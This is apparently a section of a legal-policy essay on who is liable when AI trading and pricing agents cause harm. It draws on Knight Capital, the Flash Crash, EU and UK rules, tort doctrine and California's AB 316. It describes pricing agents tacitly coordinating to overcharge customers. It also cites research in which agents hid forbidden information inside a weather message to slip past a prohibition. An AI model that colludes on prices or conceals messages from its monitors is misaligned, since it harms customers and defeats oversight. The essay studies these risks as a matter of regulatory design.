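The SEC's Market Access Rule (Rule 15c3-5), adopted in November 2010, applies to brokers and dealers that send orders straight to an exchange or let their customers do so. The Code of Federal Regulations (*17 CFR § 240.15c3–5*, 2011) requires these firms to have controls "reasonably designed" to reject orders that exceed a preset credit or capital limit, have an implausible price or size, or look like duplicates. The firm must review its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify them.

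A firm with poor controls violates the rule even if nothing goes wrong. The SEC doesn't have to prove scienter or show that anyone lost money.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, a broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares, was the first firm the SEC charged under the rule. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces Knight's failure to old code. Knight's order router split each customer order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. An abandoned function called Power Peg had once done the same, with a counter that stopped it once the customer's order was filled. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and left Power Peg on its servers without retesting it.

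In July 2012 Knight installed new code that reused the switch that had once turned on Power Peg. A technician failed to copy the code to one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work. On that server, the switch still turned on Power Peg, which could no longer stop sending orders automatically.

| Time on 1 August 2012 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8:01 a.m. | Knight's systems start sending staff emails that mention an error, "Power Peg disabled". They send 97 before the market opens, but nobody acts on them. |
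| 9:30 a.m. | The market opens and the eighth server starts sending orders without stopping. Senior staff see a huge position building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but the limit isn't connected to anything that can block orders. |
| The next 45 minutes | Engineers look for the fault while the router keeps trading. They remove the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which activates Power Peg there too. |
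| About 10:15 a.m. | Knight stops the orders. |

While trying to fill 212 customer orders, Knight had made more than 4 million trades, about 1,500 a second. It held $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold short another $3.15 billion. It lost more than $460 million, or roughly $10 million a minute. In 37 stocks, the price moved by over 10 percent while Knight accounted for more than half of the trading.

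Most of the precautions Knight lacked were inexpensive. It had no control that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it, no automatic stop linked to the firm's total exposure, and no clear instructions on when to disconnect a faulty system. The SEC thought a second person checking the installation could have prevented the episode. When Knight reviewed its controls, it mainly listed the existing ones and confirmed that they worked, without asking what would happen if the router malfunctioned.

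The SEC (2013) announced that Knight had agreed to pay a $12 million penalty and hire an independent consultant, without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC called the violation willful. In this context, willfulness is far easier to prove than scienter, since a firm need only have known what it was doing, even if it didn't know it was breaking a rule.

Knight is an imperfect model for the four shops because its software malfunctioned and Knight itself suffered most. It lost $460 million, so it had a financial reason to be careful even without a legal duty. The shops' agents work well and make their owners richer, so a duty to supervise them has to overcome the owners' interest in leaving them alone.

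### Europe's rules for trading algorithms

Article 17 of MiFID II, the EU's main law on financial markets, requires investment firms that use trading algorithms to test and monitor their systems and to prevent them from working in a way that "may create or contribute to a disorderly market". The word "contribute" helps the rule cover emergent coordination, since a firm can contribute to disorder that no single firm could cause.

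The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), usually called RTS 6, requires a firm to test a trading algorithm away from the live market before using it. The firm's testing methods must ensure that the algorithm "does not behave in an unintended manner" and keeps working under stress. A designated person must approve its use, and the firm must limit its orders, its positions and the number of exchanges it uses.

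The duties continue once the algorithm is trading. Each year the firm must assess its own systems and write a validation report. It must also check that they can handle twice the highest volume of messages and trades from the previous six months. It needs a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders. It must also record who changed the software, who approved the change and when.

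These rules predate agents built on language models, but the *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), non-binding guidance from the EU markets regulator ESMA, brings them closer to addressing such agents. The briefing suggests that it is good practice to consider new tests after retraining a machine-learning component, and that firms should watch for small adjustments that add up to a material change. A firm that rents its algorithm from a supplier remains fully responsible for following the rules and must be able to suspend trading without the supplier's consent.

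ESMA also distinguishes soft blocks, which warn a trader and can be overridden, from hard blocks, which a trader can't override alone. In 2022, a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but created an order for $444 billion. The bank's controls blocked part of it, but the trader could override a pop-up warning, and Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the rest. European share prices briefly fell, and UK regulators later fined Citigroup about £62 million.

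These duties are much more demanding than any that apply to a shop's pricing agent. But the tests RTS 6 requires mostly check whether an algorithm works with the exchange's systems and copes with heavy traffic. RTS 6 doesn't specifically require a firm to test its algorithm against other firms' algorithms.

### The Flash Crash

The US stock market crash of 6 May 2010 shows what such tests can miss. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) studied trading in the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 share index. At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 of these contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. Its algorithm aimed to sell at a rate of 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

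That instruction can make the algorithm sell more when volume rises but demand doesn't, though it sounds cautious because selling more in a busy market should disturb it less. Suppose 20,000 contracts change hands in one minute, so the algorithm sells 1,800 in the next. If fast traders then pass those contracts back and forth and volume doubles to 40,000, the algorithm sells 3,600, even though nobody new wants to buy.

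*Dynamic Coupling and Market Instability* (2020) describes how high-frequency traders rapidly exchange large orders, and shows in a model how feedback between such programs can make a market unstable without anyone intending it. Something similar happened on the afternoon when, within 13 minutes, a mutual fund's algorithm sold about 35,000 contracts and the E-mini fell by 5.1 percent.

Other firms' precautions then made it harder to find a buyer. According to the official findings summarised in *Heterogenous criticality in high frequency finance* (2021), the sudden fall triggered risk limits that automatically halted most participants' trading, while some high-frequency firms carried on. By 2:45 p.m., offers to buy the E-mini had shrunk to less than 1 percent of their level that morning. Knight lost a huge sum because it had no automatic stop, but in this case working stops left the market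 with hardly any buyers.

The exchange ended the fall in the E-mini by pausing trading in it for five seconds. Prices stabilised when trading resumed, and the contract gained 6.4 percent over the next 23 minutes. Kirilenko and colleagues conclude that high-frequency traders didn't cause the crash but made it worse, and they recommend more use of short pauses followed by an orderly reopening.

Navinder Sarao, a trader in London who had been spoofing the E-mini that day, later pleaded guilty, though experts dispute how much he contributed to the crash. Requiring the mutual fund to set a price below which its algorithm would stop selling might also have helped. But no firm could have discovered the whole chain of events by testing its own program. The exchange could stop it because it controlled the market where all the programs traded.

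### When is a shop careless?

Outside finance, few shops have a regulator that reviews their software, so the duty to take care would come mainly from tort law. American courts often explain negligence with a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose with nobody aboard. A person is careless who skips a precaution when:

cost of the precaution < probability of the harm × size of the loss

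Suppose a shop could test its agent together with other pricing agents for $20,000 a year. Suppose also that there is a 10 percent chance that the four agents will settle on $15, and that the test would reveal this half the time. The shop would then switch to the short-sighted program, which picks the best price for the current month. It would charge $13.20 while the other three shops stayed at $15, and the total overcharge in the market would fall by about $702,000 a year. The test has a 5 percent chance of leading to this reduction, so its expected benefit is $35,100 a year. Skipping the test would be careless because that benefit exceeds its cost.

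The shop couldn't defend itself by saying that nobody else runs such tests. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a tugboat company lost two barges in a storm because its tugs had no working radios to receive the forecast. Few tugs carried radios at the time, but the court held the company liable because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

Even so, the customers' claim would probably fail, because their loss is purely economic. For carelessness to lead to liability here, a legislature would have to create the duty and say who can enforce it.

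### A reasonable alternative design

Customers might instead sue the pricing agent's developer for making a defective product. The American Law Institute's 1998 restatement of US product liability law treats a design as defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risk and omitting it made the product not reasonably safe. Courts in some states instead ask whether the product was more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect.

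US courts haven't settled whether software counts as a product. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims go ahead against the company behind the chatbot app Character.AI, but only where they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas expressed in it.

For pricing agents, a plausible alternative is the less informed design that moved towards competitive prices in Bichler and colleagues' experiment. The developer would reply that such an agent reacts slowly when costs change because it updates its plans only occasionally. A court would have to weigh that drawback against the lower risk of coordination.

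Ladder buyers usually want the safer ladder, which gives manufacturers a commercial reason to improve the design. But a shop buying a pricing agent may earn more from a harmful one, so a developer whose agent doesn't coordinate could lose customers to a rival whose agent does. This is a good argument for a legal duty that covers all developers.

The kind of loss is again the main obstacle, since product liability in the US generally covers only injuries and damage to other property.

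### The new Product Liability Directive

The EU has replaced its 1985 rules on defective products with Directive 2024/2853, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products without proof that they were careless. It explicitly covers software, whose status as a product was unclear under the old directive. This includes AI systems that customers use over the internet, but not free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

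Under the directive, a court deciding whether a product is defective must also consider the product's ability to keep learning after sale. The introductory text states that a manufacturer whose product can develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable if that behaviour causes harm. A manufacturer that still controls the software through updates can't avoid liability by showing that the defect appeared only after the sale.

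Another factor is the reasonably foreseeable effect of other products that people can be expected to use together with this one. This could make it harder for a developer that tested its AI agent only in isolation to argue that interactions with other agents were outside its responsibility, although it is uncertain whether courts would treat rivals' agents as products used "together".

Several presumptions help victims prove their claims. A court must presume a defect if the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence as required, if the product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage in ordinary use. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the victim may only need to show that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely. The manufacturer can rebut these presumptions.

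None of this helps the four shops' customers. The directive compensates individuals for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data, but not for property or data used professionally. Its introductory text says that pure economic loss shouldn't by itself create liability.

It could help with other kinds of emergent coordination. Suppose thousands of home-heating agents all retry their requests to an overloaded server, the heating stays off on a freezing night, and pipes burst. The homeowners have suffered property damage, and software that could not back off from a busy server might well be defective.

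Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Germany's justice ministry published a draft statute in September 2025, but member states often miss such deadlines. A delay would matter to victims because a person generally can't sue a private company directly under a directive that their country hasn't implemented. National courts would still have to interpret the old law in line with the directive as far as they could.

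The directive also doesn't deal with careless deployers, because it applies mainly to manufacturers. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help victims prove fault, but announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal.

### The UK's advice to businesses

In March 2026 the CMA gave businesses advice that could become a standard of care for pricing agents. It said businesses may need to audit the data and statistical methods behind their prices. For tools built on language models, it said a traditional audit might not be enough, and that businesses should consider stress-testing the wording of prompts and including explicit constraints against collusion.

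Testing prompts is the best of these ideas, because prices in Fish and colleagues' experiment depended heavily on the prompt's wording, and an owner could try a dozen versions before choosing one. Auditing the input data should reveal whether a vendor is using competitors' confidential figures, but the four silent shops use only posted prices and would pass the audit. The anti-collusion constraint is the weakest idea, at least if it is only a sentence in the prompt. A written ban of that kind made little difference in Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' experiment.

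The CMA presents these as steps businesses "may consider", so ignoring them isn't an offence. A court could still treat the advice as evidence of what a careful business would do. But the advice has a large gap as a standard of care, because it doesn't include testing a firm's agents alongside other agents.

### Four agents that each pass

Suppose each of four shops carefully tests its pricing agent before using it. The tester simulates three rivals that always charge $12, and the agent charges $12 too. When the tester raises the rivals' price to $14, the agent undercuts them at $12.80. All four agents pass because they behave as a competitive seller would. Then the shops switch them on in the same market, and within a few months every price is $15.

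The duties from finance would do little to prevent this:

| Duty on a trading firm | Equivalent for a shop | Effect on the $15 price |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on orders | A maximum price, such as $20 | None, because $15 is below the limit |
| Testing before use | Trials against simulated rivals | None if the simulated rivals don't learn |
| Records of changes | Saved prompts, model versions and notes | None directly, but investigators can reconstruct what happened |
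| Annual self-assessment | A yearly review of prices and margins | May reveal the problem, after up to $2.52 million in overcharges |
| Kill function | A way to switch the agent off | Depends on what sets the price afterwards |

Choudhuri suggests that financial firms should need human authorisation for significant transactions, and a shop could similarly require the owner to approve any price increase above 10 percent. But an agent could still raise a price from $12 to $15 without approval, in five increases of less than 5 percent each. ESMA warns about the same problem in trading, where someone can split a blocked order into smaller ones, and expects firms to check the total as well as the pieces. A shop's limit would likewise need to count all the increases since the owner last approved a price.

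### Testing agents together

The obvious improvement is to test the four agents together in a simulated market before deploying them in a real one. Unlike someone judging real prices, the tester sets the costs and demand and therefore knows the exact competitive price. If the agents settle on $15 in a market built to have a competitive price of $12, their price is $3 above a benchmark that nobody needs to dispute.

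The four owners shouldn't organise the test themselves. The CMA tells businesses to take "extreme care" when discussing pricing algorithms with rivals, and four competitors who met to see how their agents priced together could create the previously missing evidence of an agreement. A neutral tester would have to receive sealed copies of the agents and tell each owner only whether the group had passed.

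Under RTS 6, trading firms can already use an exchange's test environments. An online marketplace could offer its sellers a similar service, and may have a reason to want low prices. If the four shops sold through a marketplace that took a percentage of their revenue, it would earn more at a price of $12, when they sell $1.2 million of goods a month, than at $15, when they sell $1.05 million. A marketplace that also sold its own products would be a less trustworthy tester.

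After a failed test, someone must still decide which shop has to change its agent. The tester could replace one agent at a time with a simple competitive program and see which replacement lowers prices most. If every replacement had the same effect, it might be fairest to require all four shops to change their agents. The test result would also go out of date as soon as one owner rewrote a prompt or a fifth shop opened.

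### Watching agents after deployment

For that reason, a duty to monitor agents is probably more useful than a duty to test them once. *The Agentic Regulator* (Kurshan, Balch and Byrd, 2025) argues that one-time validation is inadequate for financial AI systems that keep learning and interacting. It proposes software checks beside each model, further controls within each firm, independent audits, and regulators' own agents that look for collusive or destabilising patterns across firms. The regulators' agents would matter most here because they could monitor all four shops at once.

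This proposal mainly describes a system of oversight, and someone would still have to decide which patterns are harmful. A regulator could easily collect the shops' posted prices but would need to know the shops' costs to interpret them. It would also have to keep the data away from the shops, or the regulator would become the shared information source that competition authorities worry about.

Each shop can do some monitoring alone. If its margin rises from $2 to $5 while its wholesale cost stays the same, an alert should prompt the owner to investigate. A monthly check could catch this after $210,000 of overcharges in the market, while an annual check might not catch it until they reached $2.52 million. Reading the agent's messages is less reliable, because agents can coordinate without sending any. They can also disguise what they send. The CMA mentions research in which agents told not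 to share sensitive information learned to hide it in an innocent-looking message about the weather.

The owner may be reluctant to act on the alert, because if all four shops return to $12, each gives up its extra $450,000 a year. If a regulator caught only one in four shops that ignored their alerts, the penalty would have to exceed $1.8 million for each year of neglect to make compliance financially worthwhile, so a fine suited to missing paperwork would be too small.

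### Switching agents off

A kill function is simple in trading because cancelling an order leaves nothing in the market, but a shop still needs a price after it switches off its agent. If the last price stays in place, customers go on paying $15. A sensible rule would require the shop to choose a fallback in advance, such as the short-sighted program or its wholesale cost plus the margin it usually charged before it used agents.

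A duty to switch off agents should depend on the kind of harm. A shop can safely turn off its pricing agent on its own, but regulators should be wary of making every trading agent shut down at the same fall in price. In the Flash Crash, firms that stopped trading separately took buyers out of the market, while the exchange's pause stopped everyone together and gave buyers time to return.

Exponential backoff is a better solution for overloaded systems than switching anything off. A program waits longer after each failed request, for example 1 second, then 2, 4, 8 and 16, with a little randomness so that different programs don't all retry at once. An agent following this rule would make six requests in 31 seconds, while the agents in Anthropic's job-queue experiment, which asked 30 times a second, would make about 930.

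In this case, unusually, a duty that each firm can follow on its own solves much of the group's problem. An inspector can check compliance by testing one agent against a simulated server that is always busy. High prices have no equally simple fix, because a pricing agent can't tell from its own behaviour alone whether the market is competitive.

### Should compliance excuse a firm?

Firms would like a rule that protects them if they have done all the tests the law requires. Such a rule would give them a strong reason to test, and it seems fair to an owner who took every required precaution. The Warner bill's exception for reasonable steps took roughly this approach.

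But if all four shops had tested their agents separately and the law excused them all, customers would still lose $2.52 million a year. The shops would also have little reason to invent better tests than the required ones. Compliance can also easily become a formality. Knight's chief executive signed the annual certificate less than five months before the failure.

US tort law generally treats compliance with a safety regulation as evidence of care, but not conclusive proof. Under the EU's new product liability rules, a manufacturer similarly cannot escape liability merely because its product met the applicable standards, though it can if a legal requirement itself caused the defect.

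A better compromise for pricing agents would be to excuse compliant firms from fines until they know of the coordination or should have known from a working alert. An owner who left the agent on after that would be choosing to keep the $15 price. The CMA's leniency policy, which rewards firms for confessing to cartels, wouldn't give these shops much reason to come forward, because they have no cartel to confess. A legislature could give them one by protecting a shop from fines if it promptly reported the problem and switched to its fallback price.

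## Strict liability of the firm that deploys the agent

If the four shops have run every test the law requires and their agents still settle on $15, the customers bear the loss under a negligence rule. Under strict liability for deployers, the shops would pay, and a court would need to determine only whether their agents caused harm and how much.

### How carefully, and how often

The usual economic argument for strict liability comes from Shavell's *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980). One of its examples is taxi drivers. Under negligence, a careful driver pays nothing for the accidents that still happen. Fares therefore leave out the cost of those accidents, so passengers take too many rides and too many pedestrians get hurt. If drivers had to pay for every accident they caused, they would raise fares by the expected cost and people would ride less. Like negligence, strict liability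 makes people take care, but it also makes them do risky things less often.

The same reasoning applies to a shop deciding whether to use a pricing agent at all. Suppose all four shops have tested their agents thoroughly, and there is still a 10 percent chance each year that the agents will settle on $15. If they do, each shop will earn an extra $450,000, and its customers will overpay by $630,000. Suppose the agent also saves the shop $10,000 a year in staff time.

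| Expected yearly effect on one shop | Negligence | Strict liability |
|---|---|---|
| Staff time saved | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Extra profit (10% of $450,000) | $45,000 | $45,000 |
| Compensation paid (10% of $630,000) | $0 | −$63,000 |
| Total | $55,000 | −$8,000 |

A careful shop would use the agent under negligence but not under strict liability. Not using it is better, because the shop and its customers together would lose $8,000 from its use. Strict liability still doesn't cover people who don't buy at $15 but would have bought at $12. They lose an expected $13,500 per shop. If the agent saved $20,000 in staff time, a strictly liable shop would come out $2,000 ahead and use it, even though these people would lose far more than that.

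Strict liability also spares courts from judging precautions they can't easily see. Shavell (2018), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, gives the example of a construction firm with an old crane. Under negligence, the firm might keep the crane because an injured person would struggle to prove that a careful firm would have replaced it. Under strict liability, the firm would pay for any crane accident, so it would buy a new crane if it was worth the money. A court would need to determine only causation and the size of the harm.

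This argument is strong in the case of AI agents, because a few words in a prompt can change the prices an agent sets, and a judge would have trouble saying which wording a reasonable shop would have chosen. A strictly liable shop would have a reason to find the safer wording even if no court knew about it. Shavell quotes Oliver Wendell Holmes, later a Supreme Court justice, who wrote in 1881 that the safest way to secure care may be to "throw the risk upon the person who decides what precautions shall be taken".

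The 1980 model fits overcharges less well than accidents because it assumes that sellers compete and have no monopoly power. A taxi driver can sensibly raise fares to cover the cost of accidents, but a shop that raised its prices to cover compensation for overcharging would only owe more compensation.

The shop would still have a reason to lower its price. If it charges $15 and pays back $3 on every unit, it keeps the old profit of $2 per unit but sells 7,500 fewer units a month, so it ends the year $180,000 worse off than at $12. This assumes that customers collect the full overcharge. If they recover less than about 71 percent of it, the shop still earns more at $15. Few customers would sue over $36 a year, so the rule would depend on class actions or on a regulator collecting the money for them.

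### Employees, animals and explosives

An employer is liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their jobs, even if it hired and supervised them carefully. Courts can interpret "in the course of their jobs" broadly. In *Ira S. Bushey & Sons v. United States* (1968), a drunken sailor returning to his ship turned some wheels on the wall of a dry dock, and part of the dock sank. Turning the wheels did nothing for his employer, the government, but the Second Circuit still held the government liable because such mishaps are a characteristic risk of running ships. By that reasoning, a shop couldn't escape liability for what its pricing agent did just because the agent's behavior was strange.

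*Operational Agency* objects that software can't be a legal agent because agency requires the consent of two legal persons, and that an AI's independence weakens the control on which an employer's liability traditionally rests. A legislature could still decide to treat software like an employee for this purpose. A harder problem is that employers are usually liable only for wrongs their employees commit. If a human pricing manager at each shop had watched the other shops and charged $15, the managers would have committed no tort and their employers would owe nothing. Under the same rule, the shops would also owe nothing if agents replaced the managers.

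Animals seem a closer match, because an owner's liability does not depend on the animal having a guilty mind. The keeper of a wild animal is liable for the harm it does, even if the keeper caged it carefully. Under traditional US rules, a dog's owner is strictly liable only after learning that the dog is dangerous. A model that researchers had already found coordinating on prices would resemble a dog that has bitten someone. In many places, owners of straying cattle are also strictly liable for damage to a neighbour's land, which is a fair comparison for agents that flood someone else's server with requests.

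If German courts treated AI agents like animals, a firm's liability would depend on the kind of animal chosen for the comparison. Shavell notes that the German civil code's one strict liability provision covers certain "luxury" animals. A farmer can escape liability for a working animal by proving reasonable care, and a pricing agent that earns its owner's living looks more like a working animal than a pet. French courts go much further and hold people strictly liable for harm done by things under their control, such as a delivery truck in one leading case. But a "thing" in that case law is a physical object, so the rule does not easily fit software.

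The remaining model is liability for abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting. Under the American Law Institute's current restatement of tort law, an activity qualifies only if it is uncommon and creates a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care. Shavell criticizes the requirement that the activity be uncommon. US courts have treated operating a dam, irrigating crops and transporting hazardous substances as common, although some are very dangerous. He found no other country with this requirement, and traces it to the advisers who drafted the first restatement in 1938.

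Pricing agents resemble explosives in one way, since four careful shops can still do serious harm with them. But the agents are already becoming common. Even if courts followed Shavell and dropped the requirement that the activity be uncommon, the shops' customers would still lose, because an overcharge isn't physical harm.

### Risky agents without intentions

Ayres and Balkin (2024) argue in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* that because AI programs create risks for other people without having intentions as humans do, responsibility should fall on the people and companies that design and use them. To assign this responsibility, the law can either presume that a program intended the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions, or ignore intention and require a standard of conduct, such as reasonable care.

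They argue that courts consider people's state of mind mainly to protect human freedom, since people who fear liability may avoid saying or doing harmless things, and that a program has no freedom to protect. This is only partly convincing, because liability can also discourage the firm behind the program. Honest trades also move prices, and a trading firm might stop making them if a court could presume that its agent intended every foreseeable price movement.

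Their main principle is that nobody should get a lower duty of care by replacing a person with an AI. They accept strict liability where a human doing the same thing would face it, but they mostly propose a duty of reasonable care. Their presumption of intent could help against the agent that bought shares at a loss to move a benchmark, because it would supply the missing intent. It would not help the shops' customers, because even if a court presumed that all four agents intended to charge $15, human sellers may lawfully intend that too.

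Gervais and Nay (2026) think an AI's own conduct is more revealing than this. In *The Phantom Agent*, they cite experiments in which agents persist with goals and form new strategies. They propose factors for treating an AI's conduct as intentional under particular legal rules, without making the AI a legal person.

*Operational Agency* instead uses the AI's design and behaviour as evidence of human fault. The agent's objective is evidence of intent, its predictions are evidence of what people should have foreseen, and its safeguards are evidence of care. A company couldn't call a harm unforeseeable if its own system had logged a prediction of it. For example, if a shop's agent wrote in its notes that the other shops would probably follow a price increase to $15, a court could treat the result as something the shop or the developer should have foreseen.

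This is a more promising use of agents' notes than trying to prove what a person wanted. But the proposal is explicitly not strict liability. Under it, nobody is at fault if neither a reasonable developer nor the system itself could have predicted the harm and weak safeguards didn't enable it. A pricing vendor could hardly rely on that exception after years of published experiments, but the exception would probably excuse the first firms whose agents coordinated in some new way.

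The proposal also includes a graph that links people, companies and AI agents, with each link weighted by its contribution to the harm. This suits a case in which a developer carelessly builds a tool and a user misuses it. In the silent four-shop case, however, the most important links are between the agents, and no person designed them.

### Why not the developer?

Holmes's remark could support making the developer pay, because the developer decides many of the precautions. A vendor can change a thousand shops' agents with one update, while a shop owner may control little more than a prompt. *Operational Agency* would put the main responsibility on the developer when weak safeguards fail predictably after a user makes an innocent request, and on the user when the user deliberately defeats strong safeguards.

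Courts may also hold vendors directly liable. PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026), which summarises an analysis by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, describes a discrimination case against the software company Workday. The court let the claims proceed on the theory that Workday's screening tool acted as an agent of the employers using it, so Workday itself could be liable.

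However, a pricing vendor doesn't receive the extra profit. Suppose it charges each of the four shops $5,000 a year. If it alone had to pay the $2.52 million overcharge, it would probably stop selling pricing agents or charge every shop far more, including shops in competitive markets where the agent does no harm. The company that trained the underlying language model is even less closely connected to the overcharge, since people also use its model to write emails and code.

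The shop chooses the agent's goal, keeps most of the money and decides which products to put under the agent's control. That last choice sets the level of activity, which strict liability is supposed to influence. It therefore makes sense for customers to claim from the shop, which can bargain with the vendor over who ultimately bears the cost. Frankfurt Kurnit warns that such contracts don't bind consumers, so a shop couldn't use its contract with the vendor to reject its customers' claims.

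### What California's AB 316 does

Under California's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue that "the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". The law firm Baker Botts calls this prohibition "narrow but targeted".

The legislative analysis reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 316* (2025) describes the bill as "largely preemptive" and notes that nobody had legally tested the defence. In the best-known similar attempt, Air Canada suggested that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own false promise of a discount. A Canadian tribunal rejected this in 2024.

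The trade group TechNet opposed AB 316 because it feared the bill would impose strict liability for any harm associated with AI. In its analysis, *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection replied that the bill didn't change the basis for liability. In September 2025 the Senate made this clearer by adding that defendants may still raise any other defence, including evidence about causation or foreseeability, and may show that other people or entities were at fault. The Assembly approved the final version 78 to 0.

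The four shops would therefore have plenty left to argue in a California court:

| Argument | Does AB 316 allow it? |
|---|---|
| "Our agent chose $15 by itself." | No |
| "Charging $15 is legal." | Yes, because customers must still prove a legal wrong |
| "Nobody could have foreseen that separate agents would coordinate." | Yes, as evidence about foreseeability |
| "Our agent could hold that price only because the other three did." | Yes, as evidence about causation |
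| "The vendor designed the agent badly." | Yes, as evidence of comparative fault |
| "The agent itself should bear part of the blame." | Probably not, because software isn't a legal person or entity |

*Request for Signature* (2025), a letter by the Children's Advocacy Institute, one of AB 316's sponsors, compares the barred defence to a negligent owner blaming a dangerous dog. But AB 316 has no rule like the one in California's dog-bite statute, which makes owners pay for bites even if the dog had never been vicious before. The letter says that people who make or use AI should be "equally responsible or not responsible" as those who make or use any other machine.

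In its analysis, the committee also asked whether owners of a rogue AI would claim that it had acted outside its duties, as employers sometimes claim about employees. AB 316 should bar that defense if it means only that the AI acted by itself. But a defendant could use much the same facts to argue that the harm was unforeseeable, which the statute allows.

Liability therefore depends largely on how courts separate autonomy from foreseeability. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article on personal injuries caused by autonomous agents, argues that a harm shouldn't count as unforeseeable merely because it arose in a novel or obscure way. If courts applied this reasoning to prices, a shop couldn't escape liability just because nobody had predicted how the agents would reach $15. In an analysis reported by PYMNTS in June 2026, Frankfurt Kurnit expected disputes over chains of agents from different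 vendors but found that such cases had not fully arrived.

### Europe's retreat from strict liability

In 2020 the European Parliament called for a law much stronger than AB 316. Operators of high-risk AI systems would have had to carry insurance and pay for harm even if they had been careful, and they could not have used the system's autonomy as a defense. The proposal capped compensation at €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for property damage and certain other losses.

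In 2022 the European Commission proposed a milder approach, an AI Liability Directive that would have kept the requirement of fault but made fault-based claims easier to prove. Judges could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, under some conditions, presumed that a defendant's fault had led to what the AI did. The proposal left strict liability and compulsory insurance to a later review. The Commission abandoned the directive in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement.

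Calls for strict liability continued in 2025, when the lawyer Andrea Bertolini recommended it for high-risk systems in a study for the European Parliament, with a single operator responsible to the victim. An injured person would then not have to work out which of several companies had made a mistake.

None of these proposals would clearly have helped the four shops' customers. The EU's AI Act treats hiring and credit scoring as high-risk uses but not ordinary retail pricing, and the Parliament's 2020 text focused on injury and property damage. The new Product Liability Directive doesn't cover purely economic losses.

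### Strict liability for a lawful price

Under strict liability, customers don't have to show that a shop was careless, but they still have to show that it did something the law counts as a wrong. That is easy when a blasting company sends a rock through someone's roof, because people have a right not to have their roofs smashed. It is harder for the shop's customers, because they have no general right to buy at $12.

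Customers' claims are also weaker because their loss is purely economic. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), businesses near a gas storage facility lost income after a months-long leak drove thousands of residents from their homes. California's Supreme Court held that the businesses couldn't recover purely economic losses in negligence. If these businesses couldn't recover from a company they accused of carelessness, customers who knowingly paid a posted price have little chance.

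People who lose only money can recover it in exceptional cases. In the Air Canada case, a passenger recovered about 650 Canadian dollars because he had relied on false information from the airline's chatbot. A $15 price tag is truthful, so a buyer who overpaid because pricing agents coordinated could not recover on the same ground.

To make strict liability cover overcharges, a legislature would have to tie liability to an outcome. It could require a firm to refund the excess to its customers when its agent keeps prices above the competitive level by coordinating with other firms' agents. This is outcome-based liability imposed on the deployer, and it requires the same difficult estimate of the competitive price. Without the coordination requirement, firms would also have to pay when a shortage or customer loyalty had raised the price.

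The trigger would also make a firm liable for a price set by software when it would owe nothing for the same price set by human managers. Ayres and Balkin explain why switching to AI shouldn't lower a firm's duty, but that doesn't justify raising it. The best justification for a higher duty is that agents may coordinate in markets where people would have failed to, and that software is easier to correct than a manager.

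Shops could try to avoid strict liability by having an employee approve each price the agent suggests. The Atlantic City case suggests that such approval may be little more than a formality, so the rule would have to cover prices that an agent recommends as well as those it sets itself.

### When the agents break something

The rule works much better for physical damage. Suppose the four shops' purchasing agents all order from the same refrigerated warehouse. One night its computer system responds slowly, the agents keep repeating their requests, and the system crashes. The freezers shut down and food belonging to other companies spoils.

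| Loss | Kind of loss | Result under deployer strict liability |
|---|---|---|
| $200,000 of spoiled food | Property damage | The shops pay if their agents caused the crash |
| $50,000 to repair the system and restore its data | Damage to a computer system | The shops probably pay, though courts disagree about whether data is property |
| $80,000 of sales lost by restaurants waiting for deliveries | Pure economic loss | The restaurants usually get nothing |
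| $2.52 million a year of overcharges | Pure economic loss from a lawful price | Customers get nothing without an outcome trigger |

The owners of the food must show that the agents' requests crashed the system, which the warehouse's logs should help to establish. They don't need to prove an agreement or a guilty mind. They can also show damage without estimating a competitive price, because the food was edible before the crash and isn't now.

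The law already protects computer systems from some overloading. In *eBay v. Bidder's Edge* (2000), Bidder's Edge used software to search eBay's site about 100,000 times a day, at most around 1.5 percent of the requests eBay received. A federal court in California ordered the company to stop while the case continued. The court worried that other companies would do the same and that their combined searches would slow or crash the site. The ruling is a useful precedent for harm that no single firm could cause, though it concerned an order to stop rather than compensation.

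The warehouse could also have protected itself by limiting requests. Shavell's 1980 article proves that, when victims can help to prevent accidents, no liability rule based only on care and harm gives both sides ideal incentives. If victims always recover their losses, they have little reason to reduce their own exposure. A sensible rule would therefore reduce the warehouse's compensation if it had carelessly allowed unlimited requests, but the warehouse and the shops would still owe the owners of the food just as much.

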